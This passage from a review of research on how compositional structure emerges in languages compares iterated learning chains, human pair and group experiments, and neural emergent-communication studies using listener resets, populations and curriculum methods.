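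Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for the same interplay in natural language. They started with 50,000 passages of ordinary text and ran chains of ten generations with two small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the previous generation's text, so only the text carried over. This resembles a reset, except that the new learner already knows English.

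They measured structure with a version of topographic similarity that asks whether sentences with similar participants and roles also have similar grammar. In some chains they kept all the text. In others they kept a random 70% of the passages, or the best 70% according to a larger model. The averages over five runs with Llama 2 were:

| Training text | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
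|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, accuracy on a separate test of compositional generalisation also rose and then fell, from 0.34 to 0.39 to 0.21. With the quality filter, it was 0.41 in the last generation. Mistral showed the same pattern.

Guo, Wu and Yiu attribute the initial rise in structure to the pressure to simplify and the later fall to the lack of pressure to communicate. To check that the rise was not just the removal of noise, they also started chains with completely regular artificial text. Structure rose again, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. This small rise is weak support for their explanation.

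The theory also does not clearly predict that the structure score would fall. In Kirby and colleagues' chains without a filter, distinctions disappeared, but the score ended well above where it started because the remaining words followed simple rules. A falling score suggests that the link between meaning and form became less orderly, which could also happen if the models' mistakes accumulated. In that case, a filter that removed badly written passages would help even if ambiguity were not the problem.

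### A quality filter compared with a listener

The larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could find answers to questions in the passage, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary kept its meaning. Finding answers and summarising depend on getting the content out of the text, as a listener has to. Randomly removing the same number of passages did not help, so the benefit did not come from having less data. It also did not depend on one family of models, since structure in the last generation was 0.47 when an unrelated model, Flan-T5-XL, did the scoring.

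In other respects, the filter is a poor substitute for a listener. In a referential game, the speaker has a particular object to convey. The language models had no such target and simply continued a prompt, and the scoring model judged whatever content the passage had.

The quality filter also scores each passage separately, but ambiguity depends on how messages compare with one another. Thousands of nearly identical passages could all be clear, consistent and easy to summarise. Kirby and colleagues' much simpler filter does compare messages, so it would catch a label that stood for two pictures. Even with the quality filter, vocabulary shrank by a fifth over ten generations, compared with a half without it.

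The most serious difference is that the scoring model has already been trained on human-written English. A newly initialised listener can use any code it can learn to decode, including one that nobody has used before. The scoring model gives higher scores to text that works as English, so it can pull each generation back towards the language of the original passages. Guo, Wu and Yiu found little correlation between the scores and similarity to the scoring model's own writing, but the model could still score well-formed English higher.

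These results are good evidence that selecting text by its content can preserve structure when random selection cannot, but weaker evidence that communication is the reason. One useful control would keep the most fluent 70% of passages without testing whether a reader can recover their content. A closer imitation of the game would give the writing model a set of facts and keep its text only if a reader could use it to tell those facts from similar ones.

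### Language models with an actual listener

In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had two copies of Llama 3 70B play a referential game. The 27 possible objects varied in shape, colour and number, and their initial names were random syllables. The models' weights never changed. Each model learned the language from a vocabulary of 15 objects in its prompt, which the game updated.

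In 15 simulations of a single generation, the listener picked the right object in about 70% to 75% of rounds, well above chance. The names also became more structured during the game, before any transmission to new learners. These models had already been trained on human languages, unlike newly initialised networks.

The researchers then continued six of the simulations as chains of eight generations. The language became much easier to reproduce after the first generation, but communication did not improve. The share of distinct names among the 27 objects fell from 71% to 52%, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the rise in topographic similarity was not significant.

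Guo, Wu and Yiu cite this result as an example of transmission without pressure to communicate, yet the models did play a game in every generation. Failure in the game had little consequence, because a name the listener misunderstood still entered the vocabulary, marked as a failure. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this marker did not create enough pressure. They also point out that once a name appears twice in the prompt, the model becomes more likely to use it again.

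The game may also have been too easy. If 14 names covered 27 objects, with almost every name shared by two, a listener choosing among five random candidates could still be right 93% of the time. The rule for choosing which vocabulary to pass on may also have favoured ambiguous ones. Of the two final vocabularies in each generation, the researchers kept the one with higher topographic similarity, a score that can rise when a language drops a distinction. In the most structured vocabulary from their single-generation simulations, "wipupepi" referred to two objects of the third shape, whatever their colour.

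A follow-up paper, *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), argues that repeated transmission between language models gradually adapts text to the models' preferences instead of people's. A listener that is also a language model may not correct this, because it can pressure the speaker to keep only the distinctions the listener needs.

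## Experiments with human pairs, chains and small groups

Researchers compared chains with permanent pairs in experiments on people before doing so in deep networks. Kirby and colleagues (2015) concluded from simulations and laboratory experiments that a language becomes compositional only if people both communicate with it and pass it on to new learners. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) agreed that two pressures are necessary, but they obtained structured languages from groups that never gained a new member.

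### New pairs and unchanging pairs

The 2015 experiment used 12 pictures, which combined three shapes with four textures. Two people learned random labels for the pictures and then played a communication game over networked computers. They took turns as director, who sent a label, and matcher, who picked the picture from several alternatives. In the chain condition, the researchers then taught a new pair the last label that one member of the previous pair had used for each picture. In the other condition, which Kirby and colleagues called a closed group, the same pair continued throughout.

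As in the 2008 study, they measured structure with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a language's topographic similarity exceeds the average when its labels are randomly shuffled.

The chains developed compositional languages. In his 2017 review, Kirby describes languages with a prefix for shape and a suffix for texture, or the reverse. The permanent pairs largely kept their initial random labels. Their languages kept their distinctions but did not become compositional.

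Kirby and colleagues explain this by the trade-off in Smith, Tamariz and Kirby's 2013 Bayesian model. New learners favour compressible languages, people who communicate need expressive ones, and a compositional language is both. Two people who have used the same 12 labels for many rounds know them well and have no reason to simplify them. The 2008 chains without communication had produced the opposite outcome, simple but ambiguous languages.

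The evidence that structure grows in chains is stronger than the evidence that permanent pairs keep holistic languages. For chains, Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, cites a replication by Beckner, Pierrehumbert and Hay (2017), which he describes as more adequately powered than the original experiments. He cites only the 2015 study for permanent pairs.

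Raviv and colleagues list three further replications, but at least one does not test permanent pairs. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which people named triangles and the names were passed on to new learners. Without any pressure for expressivity, the learners' words came to divide the triangles into categories. An artificial pressure for expressivity did not produce compositional words. When the learners also communicated, the words developed internal structure. This supports the claim that chains need communication, but since none of the experiments used permanent pairs, it cannot show that people who communicate need a chain.

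### The language the pairs began with

Like the Bayesian pairs in the 2013 model, the permanent pairs started with a holistic language, so the result does not show what a pair would do with little or no language to preserve.

In the 2015 study's simulations, according to Smith, agents that only communicated could develop compositional languages if they had seen little of any language beforehand or if only their last few interactions influenced their behaviour. In both cases, the agents have little evidence for the old labels, so their preference for simplicity has more influence.

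Smith also describes an experiment by Winters, Kirby and Smith in which participants received minimal training in a small language before using it together. As the participants communicated, they reorganised the language in ways that fit a preference for simplicity. This gave Kirby and Smith's group evidence that interaction can favour simple languages before Raviv and colleagues published their reply.

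People who have barely learned a language also abandon it easily. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 15 human pairs the same game that their language models had played, with random labels for 15 of the 27 objects. After two rounds of exposure, participants reproduced only about 10% of the labels exactly. Once they began to communicate, they quickly replaced most of the labels and kept only fragments. They picked the right object from four 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the fourth.

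Pairs with more structured labels communicated better and named unfamiliar objects more consistently. This relationship does not show that structure increased over the rounds. Some of the new patterns also had limited use. For example, one pair expressed "two green shapes" as "pufepufe", a method that becomes unwieldy for large numbers.

### Groups of four with changing partners

Raviv and colleagues argue that ordinary communication creates its own pressure for compressibility. With one partner and 12 pictures, people can memorise a separate label for each picture. Memorising becomes harder when they have several partners, each with their own variants, or when they must keep naming new things. A systematic label helps in both cases because a partner can work out its meaning without agreeing on it beforehand. Kirby and colleagues had also discussed larger vocabularies and populations, but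 only as influences on languages that pass to new learners.

Raviv and colleagues tested their argument with 24 Dutch speakers in six groups of four. Each scene showed one of four unfamiliar shapes moving in a straight line and had its own fill pattern, so participants could have named every scene individually. In each group, each member first invented labels for two of eight scenes, and everyone saw all eight labels three times.

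They then played seven rounds of a guessing game in pairs and changed partners after every round. In each game, one person typed a label and the other chose from eight scenes. The researchers added three scenes per round from the second round to the sixth, which brought the total to 23. Participants could change any label if they thought a different one would work better. After the last round, each person labelled all 23 scenes alone.

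The experiment differed from the earlier one in several ways:

| | Permanent pairs, 2015 | Groups of four, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Partners per person | 1 | 3 |
| Things to name | 12 throughout | 8 at first, 23 by the sixth round |
| Source of the first labels | Random labels from the researchers | Participants' own inventions |

Raviv and colleagues measured structure by correlating differences between labels with differences in shape and direction of motion. They used the raw correlation instead of a z-score because z-scores grow with the number of scenes. Structure increased significantly over the rounds, and their table gives a coefficient of 1.19 (standard error 0.22, *p* = 0.002). The text instead gives a standard error of 0.1 and a *t*-value of 4.4, which are inconsistent because 1.19 divided by 0.1 is almost 12.

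The coefficient cannot be the change per round, because a correlation cannot rise by more than 1 in a single round. If Raviv and colleagues used the standard rescaling for this kind of model, the correlation averaged 0.44 and rose by about 0.25 over the whole experiment. Some groups reached 0.6.

In the last test, one participant labelled a scene "hakima-hi-mwahp". "Hakima" named the shape, "hi" meant up and "mwahp" meant right. "Hakima" had begun as a label for one scene, and the group later extended it to every scene with that shape. Other groups divided up the directions differently. One used seven single-letter endings, and another varied the order of the parts and doubled some of them.

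Since a systematically ambiguous language can also have a high correlation, Raviv and colleagues added an algorithm that searches for pieces of labels that reliably occur with a particular shape or direction. In the language with "hakima", it found the main parts they had already identified by eye.

The languages were still far from complete. According to the statistical model, typical success rose from about 29% in the first round to 58% in the seventh, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. At the end, two members' labels for the same scene were only about 50% similar on average. However, scenes that entered the game later had more stable labels from the start, as expected if participants were building them from familiar parts.

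These results show that a language can become more structured without new generations, but not that it would do so in permanent pairs. Two people playing together for the first time could have different labels for the same scene, so each had to interpret a language that had partly developed with other partners. Changing partners therefore tests a language on people who did not help develop all of its labels, much as transmission does, although a new partner, unlike a new learner, already has labels from earlier games.

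### Several partners or a growing set of scenes

To separate the two pressures, Raviv and colleagues added 18 groups from an extended version of the experiment, six with four members and 12 with eight. These groups played seven more rounds with the same 23 scenes and then took a second test. Structure increased across all 24 groups, mostly in the first half of the experiment, when the numbers of scenes and partners were both still growing.

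The researchers then predicted structure from the round, the number of scenes a person had seen and the number of partners they had met. When considered separately, seeing more scenes and meeting more partners were each associated with more structure. When the model included both, each additional partner raised the correlation by about 0.04, while an additional scene raised it by only 0.0001, which was not significant. Raviv and colleagues concluded that having several partners was the main cause.

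The evidence for an effect of the number of partners is stronger than the evidence against an effect of the number of scenes. The number of scenes followed the same schedule in every group, which made its effect hard to separate from the effect of time. The number of partners also depended on group size, so its effect was easier to estimate. But larger groups may differ in other ways, and no one in the analysis had a single permanent partner or a fixed set of scenes from the beginning. Raviv and colleagues recommend experiments with only one of the two pressures.

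The Edinburgh researchers do not seem to have answered this study directly. Smith's review, which appeared at almost the same time, is not a reply. In a later paper, *Cumulative cultural evolution, population structure and the origin of combinatoriality* (2022), Kirby and Tamariz still cite the 2015 study as evidence that structure arises only when a language is under pressure from both learning and communication. Raviv and colleagues agree with this general claim, but the two groups disagree about whether the pressure from learning has to come from new learners.

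### Pairs that invented their own codes

An earlier paper, *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game* (Selten and Warglien, 2007), studied 152 people, each with one partner and no starting language. Both partners assigned strings of letters to the same list of geometric figures, which varied in shape, in the symbol inside and sometimes in colour. In each of at least 60 rounds, a computer chose one figure and one sender, and the round succeeded if both partners had assigned the same string to that figure. The sender paid for every letter, and both partners could revise their codes after each round.

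| Result at the end of a session | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No common code | 66 | 58% |
| Common code without a grammar | 32 | 28% |
| Common code with a non-compositional grammar | 1 | 1% |
| Common code with a compositional grammar | 14 | 12% |

Raviv and colleagues cite the last figure as 12% of pairs, but it is 12% of 113 results from 76 pairs, 37 of which played two sessions. Those results include pairs that never agreed on a code. Of the 47 results with a common code, 30% were compositional.

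Holistic codes could earn more than compositional ones under these payments, whereas both earn the same reward in a standard neural game. One set of six figures consists of circles and triangles that are either empty or contain one of two symbols. In the second stage of most sessions, two of the letters cost 2 units each and two others cost 3 each. The compositional code that Selten and Warglien print for such figures uses one letter for the shape and adds another for the symbol, if there is one, so a message costs 4 units on average. The cheapest unambiguous code uses single letters wherever possible and averages 3 units.

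In one set of second sessions, compositional codes had the advantage instead. The researchers introduced the shapes, symbols and colours, then presented 36 new combinations, each of which a pair could communicate only once. Five of 17 pairs (29%) developed a compositional code, compared with nine of the 96 results from all other sessions. All five earned more than any of the 12 pairs without one. The 17 pairs' experience from their first session may explain some of the difference, but they also had a clear reason to use a code that works for unfamiliar combinations.

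Pairs with compositional codes also handled smaller additions better. In the sessions with more letters, every pair that had a compositional code by the end of the second stage extended it to the new figures in the third, while no pair with another kind of regular code did.

Some pairs in these experiments developed a compositional code on their own, which weakens any claim that such a code requires a chain. Most pairs did not, even though the participants already spoke compositional languages. New combinations seem to make a compositional code more likely, which fits Raviv and colleagues' argument about a growing set of meanings better than their own later analysis does.

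Other researchers have found that pairs communicating without words develop increasingly structured signals. Raviv and colleagues cite Verhoef, Walker and Marghetis (2016), whose participants drew lines on a touch bar to convey concepts of time. The lines became more compositional as the pairs interacted. Nölle, Staib and colleagues (2018) found that silent gestures became more systematic when pairs had to communicate about things that were not in front of them.

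### When naming one part is enough

A larger experiment suggests that the choice of alternatives matters too. In *Function shapes form*, Mankewitz and Hawkins (2025) had 450 pairs describe black shapes to each other in a chat. In two conditions, each of the 16 shapes combined one of four top parts with one of four bottom parts. In the third condition, every shape had its own two parts. Each pair played 64 rounds, and the matcher chose from four shapes in every round.

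In one of the two conditions with shared parts, the four shapes on the screen combined two tops with two bottoms. A description of the top alone fit two shapes, so the matcher would have been right half the time. In the other condition, parts recurred from round to round, but no two shapes on the screen shared one, so naming either part was enough.

Mankewitz coded a sample of descriptions from the final round. When the shapes on the screen shared parts, 90% of the descriptions mentioned both parts. When the shapes shared no parts, 69% mentioned only one, such as "diamond bottom". The pairs in the second condition saw a world with just as much structure but developed descriptions that could each apply to four different shapes. These descriptions resemble the colour-only codes that neural pairs develop when colour is usually enough to identify the target.

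This experiment is strong evidence that communicative needs affect how people use compositional descriptions. It is much weaker evidence that pairs can create a compositional language, because the participants wrote in English, which already has words for the parts and rules for combining them. The experiment also had no chains, so it cannot show whether new learners would have preserved a distinction that the game made unnecessary.

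Participants in both the 2015 and 2019 experiments chose from several candidates, so the same issue could affect those results. A permanent pair might develop a compositional language in a game with very similar candidates but not in one where a single attribute is usually enough to identify the right one. To find out, researchers would need to vary both the candidates and the turnover of participants in the same experiment.

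### Differences between people and networks

The most obvious difference between people and neural agents is memory. The compressibility explanation assumes that people struggle to remember many unrelated labels, and the participants who reproduced only 10% of 15 labels clearly struggled. Networks with ample capacity have less trouble, so a larger vocabulary or another partner may put little pressure on them to develop a compositional language.

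But better access to the labels does not by itself make a language more expressive. *Shaping Shared Languages* compares the human pairs with pairs of language models, which had the vocabulary in their prompts and reproduced 45% of the labels exactly. In the final test, 62% of the models' labels were distinct, compared with 84% of the people's. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect, as with their chains of language models, that the game put too little pressure on the models. Human and neural learners can therefore differ in how they respond to the task as well as in how much they remember.

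Kirby addresses the concern that the chains became compositional because the participants already spoke compositional languages. The Bayesian agents in the 2015 simulations had no such experience, only a general preference for simplicity, and still reproduced the results. Prior language is therefore not necessary to explain the pattern, but it may still have influenced the participants by helping them recognise prefixes and suffixes more readily than a learner without a language would.

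Participants in both the 2015 chains and pairs already spoke a language, so this alone cannot explain why the two conditions differed. But already knowing a language could make people better than networks at exploiting the first traces of structure. Like networks, though, people usually learned more structured languages more easily in laboratory experiments that Galke and colleagues cite.

New sign languages provide some evidence from people who had no access to an existing language. Raviv and colleagues cite research by Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) on Nicaraguan Sign Language, which developed when deaf people came together as a community. More than a fifth of the first cohort expressed the manner and path of a movement compositionally, and all could combine signs into sentences. Later cohorts developed more complex structure. Some compositionality therefore appeared before a new generation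 arrived, although in a community rather than a permanent pair.

Finally, people can invent a rule deliberately and apply it to everything at once. Selten and Warglien told the 17 pairs in advance that new combinations were coming, and their participants could revise a whole list of messages between rounds. In first sessions with the larger choice of letters, partners agreed on more figures when one kept a steady code and the other adapted to it by making most of the changes. Raviv and colleagues asked participants to be creative, encouraged them to replace poor labels and offered a prize to the most successful group.

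Each person in the groups of four played only 161 games before the final test. Ren and colleagues' networks played 4,000 rounds in every generation but, unlike people, could not decide to reserve the first letter for colour. People also took turns as speaker and listener, whereas many neural experiments give each network a single role, so a speaker never has to interpret the kind of message it sends. A permanent pair of people may therefore develop a compositional code under conditions where a permanent pair of networks would not.

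## Structured codes without a full chain: new listeners, larger populations and other pressures

A full chain combines untrained learners with inherited messages, and most comparisons with permanent pairs changed both at once. Other experiments used only part of the chain, or kept the same agents and changed the game. Some of these experiments also produced more structured codes.

### One speaker and many new listeners

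Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, kept one speaker throughout and replaced only the listener. The speaker described 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes) in messages of two symbols from an alphabet of eight. An untrained listener replaced the previous one every 6,000 iterations, until the speaker had worked with 50 listeners. In the control runs, the speaker kept the same listener for all 300,000 iterations. Each condition had 1,000 runs.

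Li and Bowling expected new listeners to favour codes that are easy to teach. To measure this, they froze the speaker, trained 30 new listeners on its messages and recorded how quickly the listeners succeeded. A perfectly compositional code was much easier to teach than scrambled versions of it. This advantage stops mattering once a permanent listener has learned the code. Each new listener makes it matter again for a while, because messages that follow a pattern start to succeed sooner.

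Topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with new listeners, and the codes became easier to teach over time, whereas with a permanent listener it fell to 0.51 and the codes became harder to teach. Success ended at about 97% in both conditions. The most structured code from any run with a permanent listener scored 0.83 and used the same message for green and pink triangles. One of the better runs with new listeners reached 0.97, and only its message for the yellow circle broke the pattern. However, the average difference between the two conditions was small, at 0.08, and a typical code remained far from regular. The trend was the same with 512 objects.

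Li and Bowling then gave the speaker several listeners at once and rewarded it for their average success. They reset the listeners either in turn or all together, so that each still lasted 6,000 iterations. The final topographic similarities were:

| Number of listeners | No resets | Reset in turn | Reset together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10 | similar to resets in turn | 0.56 | 0.59 |

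Abrupt changes of listeners worked best, and one newcomer among ten had almost no effect. The researchers had expected a mixed group of listeners to help by making the changes less abrupt.

Their explanation is the entropy bonus, which rewards a speaker for varying its messages. A simplified speaker shows why timing matters. If it could settle on the best mix of messages for one object, the odds of using message $m$ rather than $m'$ would be

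$$\frac{p(m)}{p(m')}=\exp\left(\frac{R_m-R_{m'}}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $R_m$ is the success rate of message $m$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, which was 0.1. Suppose that experienced listeners understand the usual message 90% of the time, and that any other message leaves them with a one-in-five guess. While all listeners are experienced, the odds favour the usual message by about 1,100 to 1. They are still about 540 to 1 when one listener in ten is new, but only 33 to 1 when one in two is new. When all the listeners are new, the odds are even, so the speaker drifts away from its old habits and can adopt whatever the newcomers learn quickly.

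If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on a training setting. When Li and Bowling halved the weight of the bonus, new listeners no longer had a visible effect on ease of teaching. Raising the bonus from time to time for a speaker with a permanent listener would test the explanation directly.

Li and Bowling did not measure held-out accuracy. Ren et al. and Kaszyński did, and found that resetting only the listeners made the languages more structured but did not improve generalisation.

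Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, repeated the test with photographs of celebrities and 1,024 candidates per round. Resetting the only listener every 51,000 steps raised accuracy on new photographs from 89.0% to 92.2%. In populations of 10 or 50 pairs, resetting one random listener at a time changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. This fits the finding that abrupt changes work best. But the resets did not make the codes easier for new listeners to learn for other tasks.

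The training settings may explain that difference. The entropy bonus had a weight of only 0.0001, and a separate penalty discouraged rapid changes to the speaker. A reset therefore put little pressure on the speaker to revise its code. The gain in accuracy for single pairs probably had another cause, such as less overfitting by the listener.

### Newcomers among experienced agents

A new speaker can also learn a code by playing with agents that already use it, without copying saved messages. In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) tried this with Kottur and colleagues' question-and-answer game. Five questioners and five answerers played in random pairs. After every 25,000 epochs, the researchers replaced one questioner and one answerer with untrained networks, continuing for eight generations.

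A new answerer is never shown the right words and gets a reward only when a questioner understands its replies. Most questioners already know the existing code, so using it is the quickest way to succeed. In one example, an answerer with about 3,000 iterations of training used nearly the same code as an experienced one, and both caused mistakes with the same objects, such as purple circles and red triangles. An answerer from a permanent pair with equally little training had not developed a compositional code.

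Cogswell and colleagues also made the test of generalisation harder. Kottur and colleagues had withheld individual objects at random, so a code with one word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could still describe a new filled red triangle. Cogswell and colleagues instead withheld every object with certain pairs of values, such as all green dotted ones. Accuracy on this test rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration, compared with about 6% for guessing.

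The most informative control was a population of the same size that trained for just as long without replacements. Populations with replacements generalised better than this control in all four combinations of vocabulary and memory that the researchers tried, so extra networks alone cannot explain the gain. Which agents they replaced (the oldest, random ones or mostly the least successful) made little difference. Populations without replacements usually did better than single pairs, but the difference was clear in only two of the four combinations.

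The method may not carry over to more complex inputs. When Chaabouni and colleagues tried it on their photographs, preliminary results were consistently worse than with listener resets.

Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni (2020), in *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games*, replaced agents much more often. They had 16 senders and 16 receivers and replaced a quarter of each group every 5,000 iterations. Since only one sender and one receiver trained in each iteration, each agent got about 310 updates between replacements. The populations still reached success rates of around 95%.

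To test whether turnover had made the codes easier to learn, Dagan and colleagues trained new receivers with a frozen sender. The receivers learned faster and reached higher accuracy with a sender from a population than with one from an ordinary pair, but only if the researchers had always replaced the least successful agents. In Cogswell and colleagues' experiment, the choice of which agents to replace hardly mattered. Dagan and colleagues also used the same frozen sender in all ten repetitions, so their results provide little evidence of how much senders vary.

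This experiment is weaker evidence about structure, because Dagan and colleagues compared topographic similarity only among populations with turnover and did not test new combinations of attributes. Similarity was highest when newcomers had slightly altered versions of the most successful agents' network design. This shows that the learner's design matters, but not whether turnover increases structure.

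Newcomers in these populations learn from several experienced agents rather than from a single predecessor. Keur's (2026) University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *How Cultural Transmission and Individual Learning Shape the Emergence of Compositionality*, examined this difference with Bayesian learners. When agents learned from several teachers, a preference for compositional languages could emerge even if their bias towards simple languages was fairly weak. This is consistent with Griffiths and Kalish's proof that a chain converges on its learners' prior because, as Keur notes, later work showed that the proof does not hold for learners who have several teachers but assume they are hearing one language.

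Teachers' experience may matter too. Keur describes a 2015 study by Brace and colleagues in which neural networks learned from both mature agents and agents that were still learning. Compositional languages were stable only if mature teachers outnumbered immature ones. Cogswell and colleagues' populations met a similar condition, because four of the five agents in each role always stayed.

In Keur's model, neither the size of the population nor its social network seemed to affect how compositional the agents' languages became. Keur cautions that the model may not let the agents' input vary enough, and varied input is the usual explanation for why larger communities should have more regular languages.

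### Larger populations without newcomers

In experiments on people, larger groups developed more structured languages without any new members. *Shaping representation through communication* (Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) was the first neural study to suggest a similar effect. Its agents were autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from it. The researchers trained communities of up to 32 encoders and 32 decoders, pairing encoders with decoders at random in every training step.

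Tieleman and colleagues expected each encoder to drop its quirks, because any decoder in the community might receive its output. But decoders can learn the quirks of several encoders. With images of handwritten digits, a simple classifier could identify the encoder from its output 84% of the time in communities of two and 9% of the time in communities of 16, close to chance. With a more varied set of images, it identified the encoder every time. The researchers therefore added a penalty for output that could be traced to a particular encoder.

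With this penalty, larger communities reconstructed images less exactly, but their codes carried more information about what the images showed and better matched people's descriptions of the same concepts. With the more varied images, the gain in information levelled off at two to four members. These results show that having several partners can make a code less idiosyncratic, but not that it makes the code compositional, because the codes had no discrete symbols and the researchers did not test how the codes' parts combined.

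Chaabouni and colleagues used discrete messages and much larger populations. They compared each population with the average single pair and with the best of ten single pairs, because ten separate pairs need about as much computation as a population of ten. Accuracy on new images was:

| Training | Celebrity photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average single pair | 89.0% | 96.1% |
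| Best of ten single pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs with changing partners | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs with changing partners | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 10 pairs, with imitation | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| 50 pairs, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Population size alone had no consistent benefit. In the runs with imitation, speakers regularly paused to copy the messages of the most successful speaker in a random sample. This improved accuracy in all four comparisons with populations of the same size. Speakers copy others, as in a chain, but no untrained newcomers join, so copying can help even experienced speakers. Chaabouni and colleagues did not report whether imitation also made the codes more structured.

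Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, offered an explanation for why size matters so little. Suppose that $N$ senders share all their receivers, and that $\pi_i(m\mid x)$ is the probability that sender $i$ uses message $m$ for object $x$. A fully trained receiver then gives each object the probability

$$\rho^*(x\mid m)=\frac{\bar\pi(m\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_y\bar\pi(m\mid y)\,p(y)},\qquad \bar\pi(m\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i(m\mid x)$$

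where $p(x)$ is how often the object occurs. This is Bayes' rule applied to the average of all the senders. Every receiver therefore ends up the same, and the population maximises the same function as one pair whose sender switches at random among $N$ codes. The senders do not even have to agree. If one calls a blue box "aa" and another calls it "cd", the receivers can learn both names, as long as nobody uses either for something else.

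Michel and colleagues changed the training so that each receiver learned only from its own sender's messages, while senders still earned rewards for being understood by all the receivers. Because a receiver can no longer learn another sender's private names, the senders have to move towards a common code. The researchers called these populations partitioned.

The experiments on partitioned populations used objects with four attributes of ten values each. In ordinary populations, topographic similarity was about 0.30 with either 3 or 20 pairs. In partitioned populations, it was about 0.10 higher with 20 pairs than with 5. Letting receivers learn from senders other than their own even 10% of the time reduced topographic similarity, and more exposure lowered it steadily to the level of ordinary populations.

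Partitioning also helped agents understand partners they had not trained with. In one experiment, 20 pairs formed a ring and trained only with their neighbours. When agents were then paired with others from elsewhere in the ring, accuracy on the objects with four attributes was 8% after ordinary training and 40% after partitioned training. With photographs, it was 5% and 96%. Familiar partners understood almost 100% of new attribute combinations under both methods, so generalisation to new objects did not depend on the extra structure.

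The analysis explains why senders converge on one code, but not why that code is more structured, since a shared holistic code would earn the same reward. Separately trained receivers may interpret a new message more similarly if it follows a pattern. If so, they would put much the same pressure on a sender's code as a new listener does, even though they are already trained.

Partitioning treats a sender and its receiver as two halves of one agent. Galke and colleagues had similarly suggested that networks might respond to group size more as people do if each one both spoke and listened. Having both roles does not by itself guarantee a size effect, at least on agreement. In Toquebiau and colleagues' populations, where every agent took both roles, agreement on conventions stayed between 91% and 92% with 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. They did not measure compositionality in this test.

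Differences between agents may also matter. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, noted that neural experiments usually train all agents in the same way. When they varied how fast agents learned, larger populations developed more stable and more structured languages.

*Drawing with Strangers* (2026) describes a clearer benefit of group size for agents that communicate by sketching. As groups grew, sketches from different groups became more alike and resembled the objects more closely. Varying the partners on only one side of the channel did not prevent co-adaptation. However, sketches can resemble what they stand for, so separate groups can agree without inventing rules for combining symbols.

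### Changing the game for a fixed pair

A permanent pair can also face a harder game. Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs on the celebrity photographs with different numbers of candidates, then tested them all with 1,024. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 74.5% after training with 16 candidates to 89.0% after training with 1,024, a much larger gain than the one from listener resets. But the codes became no more regular as measured by topographic similarity, which they calculated from labelled features such as glasses and hair colour and which stayed between 0.12 and 0.14.

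Noise in the channel can also make codes more compositional, according to a 2021 study by Kuciński and colleagues that Keur cites as evidence. The four-object world suggests that this effect depends on the reward. Suppose each letter has a 10% chance of changing into the other. With either the compositional or the holistic code from the first section, the exact object gets through 81% of the time. In the compositional code, one changed letter spoils only one attribute, so colour and shape each get through 90% of the time. In the holistic code, a change in the second letter spoils both, and colour gets through only 82% of the time. A game that rewards each attribute separately therefore favours the compositional code, but one that rewards only the exact object does not.

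Limiting the vocabulary had helped Kottur and colleagues' pairs, especially when the researchers also erased the answering network's memory. Cogswell and colleagues found the best generalisation under the same restrictions, but on their harder test, erasing the memory made no difference to single pairs. In populations, it helped slightly with a small vocabulary and hurt slightly with a large one. The benefit Kottur and colleagues saw from erasing memory may therefore have depended on their test or been due to chance, since they did not report how much their runs varied.

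The largest improvement in a fixed pair came from teaching the agents single concepts first. *CtD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) does this with a two-step method called "Composition through Decomposition". In the first step, the sender receives several objects that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square. The receiver may have to find different blue objects, so the pair needs a word for "blue" rather than a name for a particular object. The sender stores its words in a codebook, a fixed set of learned vectors. In the second step, it combines words from the codebook to describe objects with several properties.

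Carmeli and colleagues compared this with training on combinations from the start. All the tests used new combinations. The match score measures how well individual words correspond to individual concepts:

| Objects | Accuracy, combinations only | Accuracy, concepts first | Match, combinations only | Match, concepts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five symbolic attributes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
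| Coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With the symbolic attributes, pairs described new combinations perfectly without any training in the second step. PosDis was 0.05 because the words had no fixed order, but the measure that ignores order was 0.98. The method did not help with QR codes, whose visible parts do not correspond to separate attributes. The results were less clear for photographs of everyday scenes.

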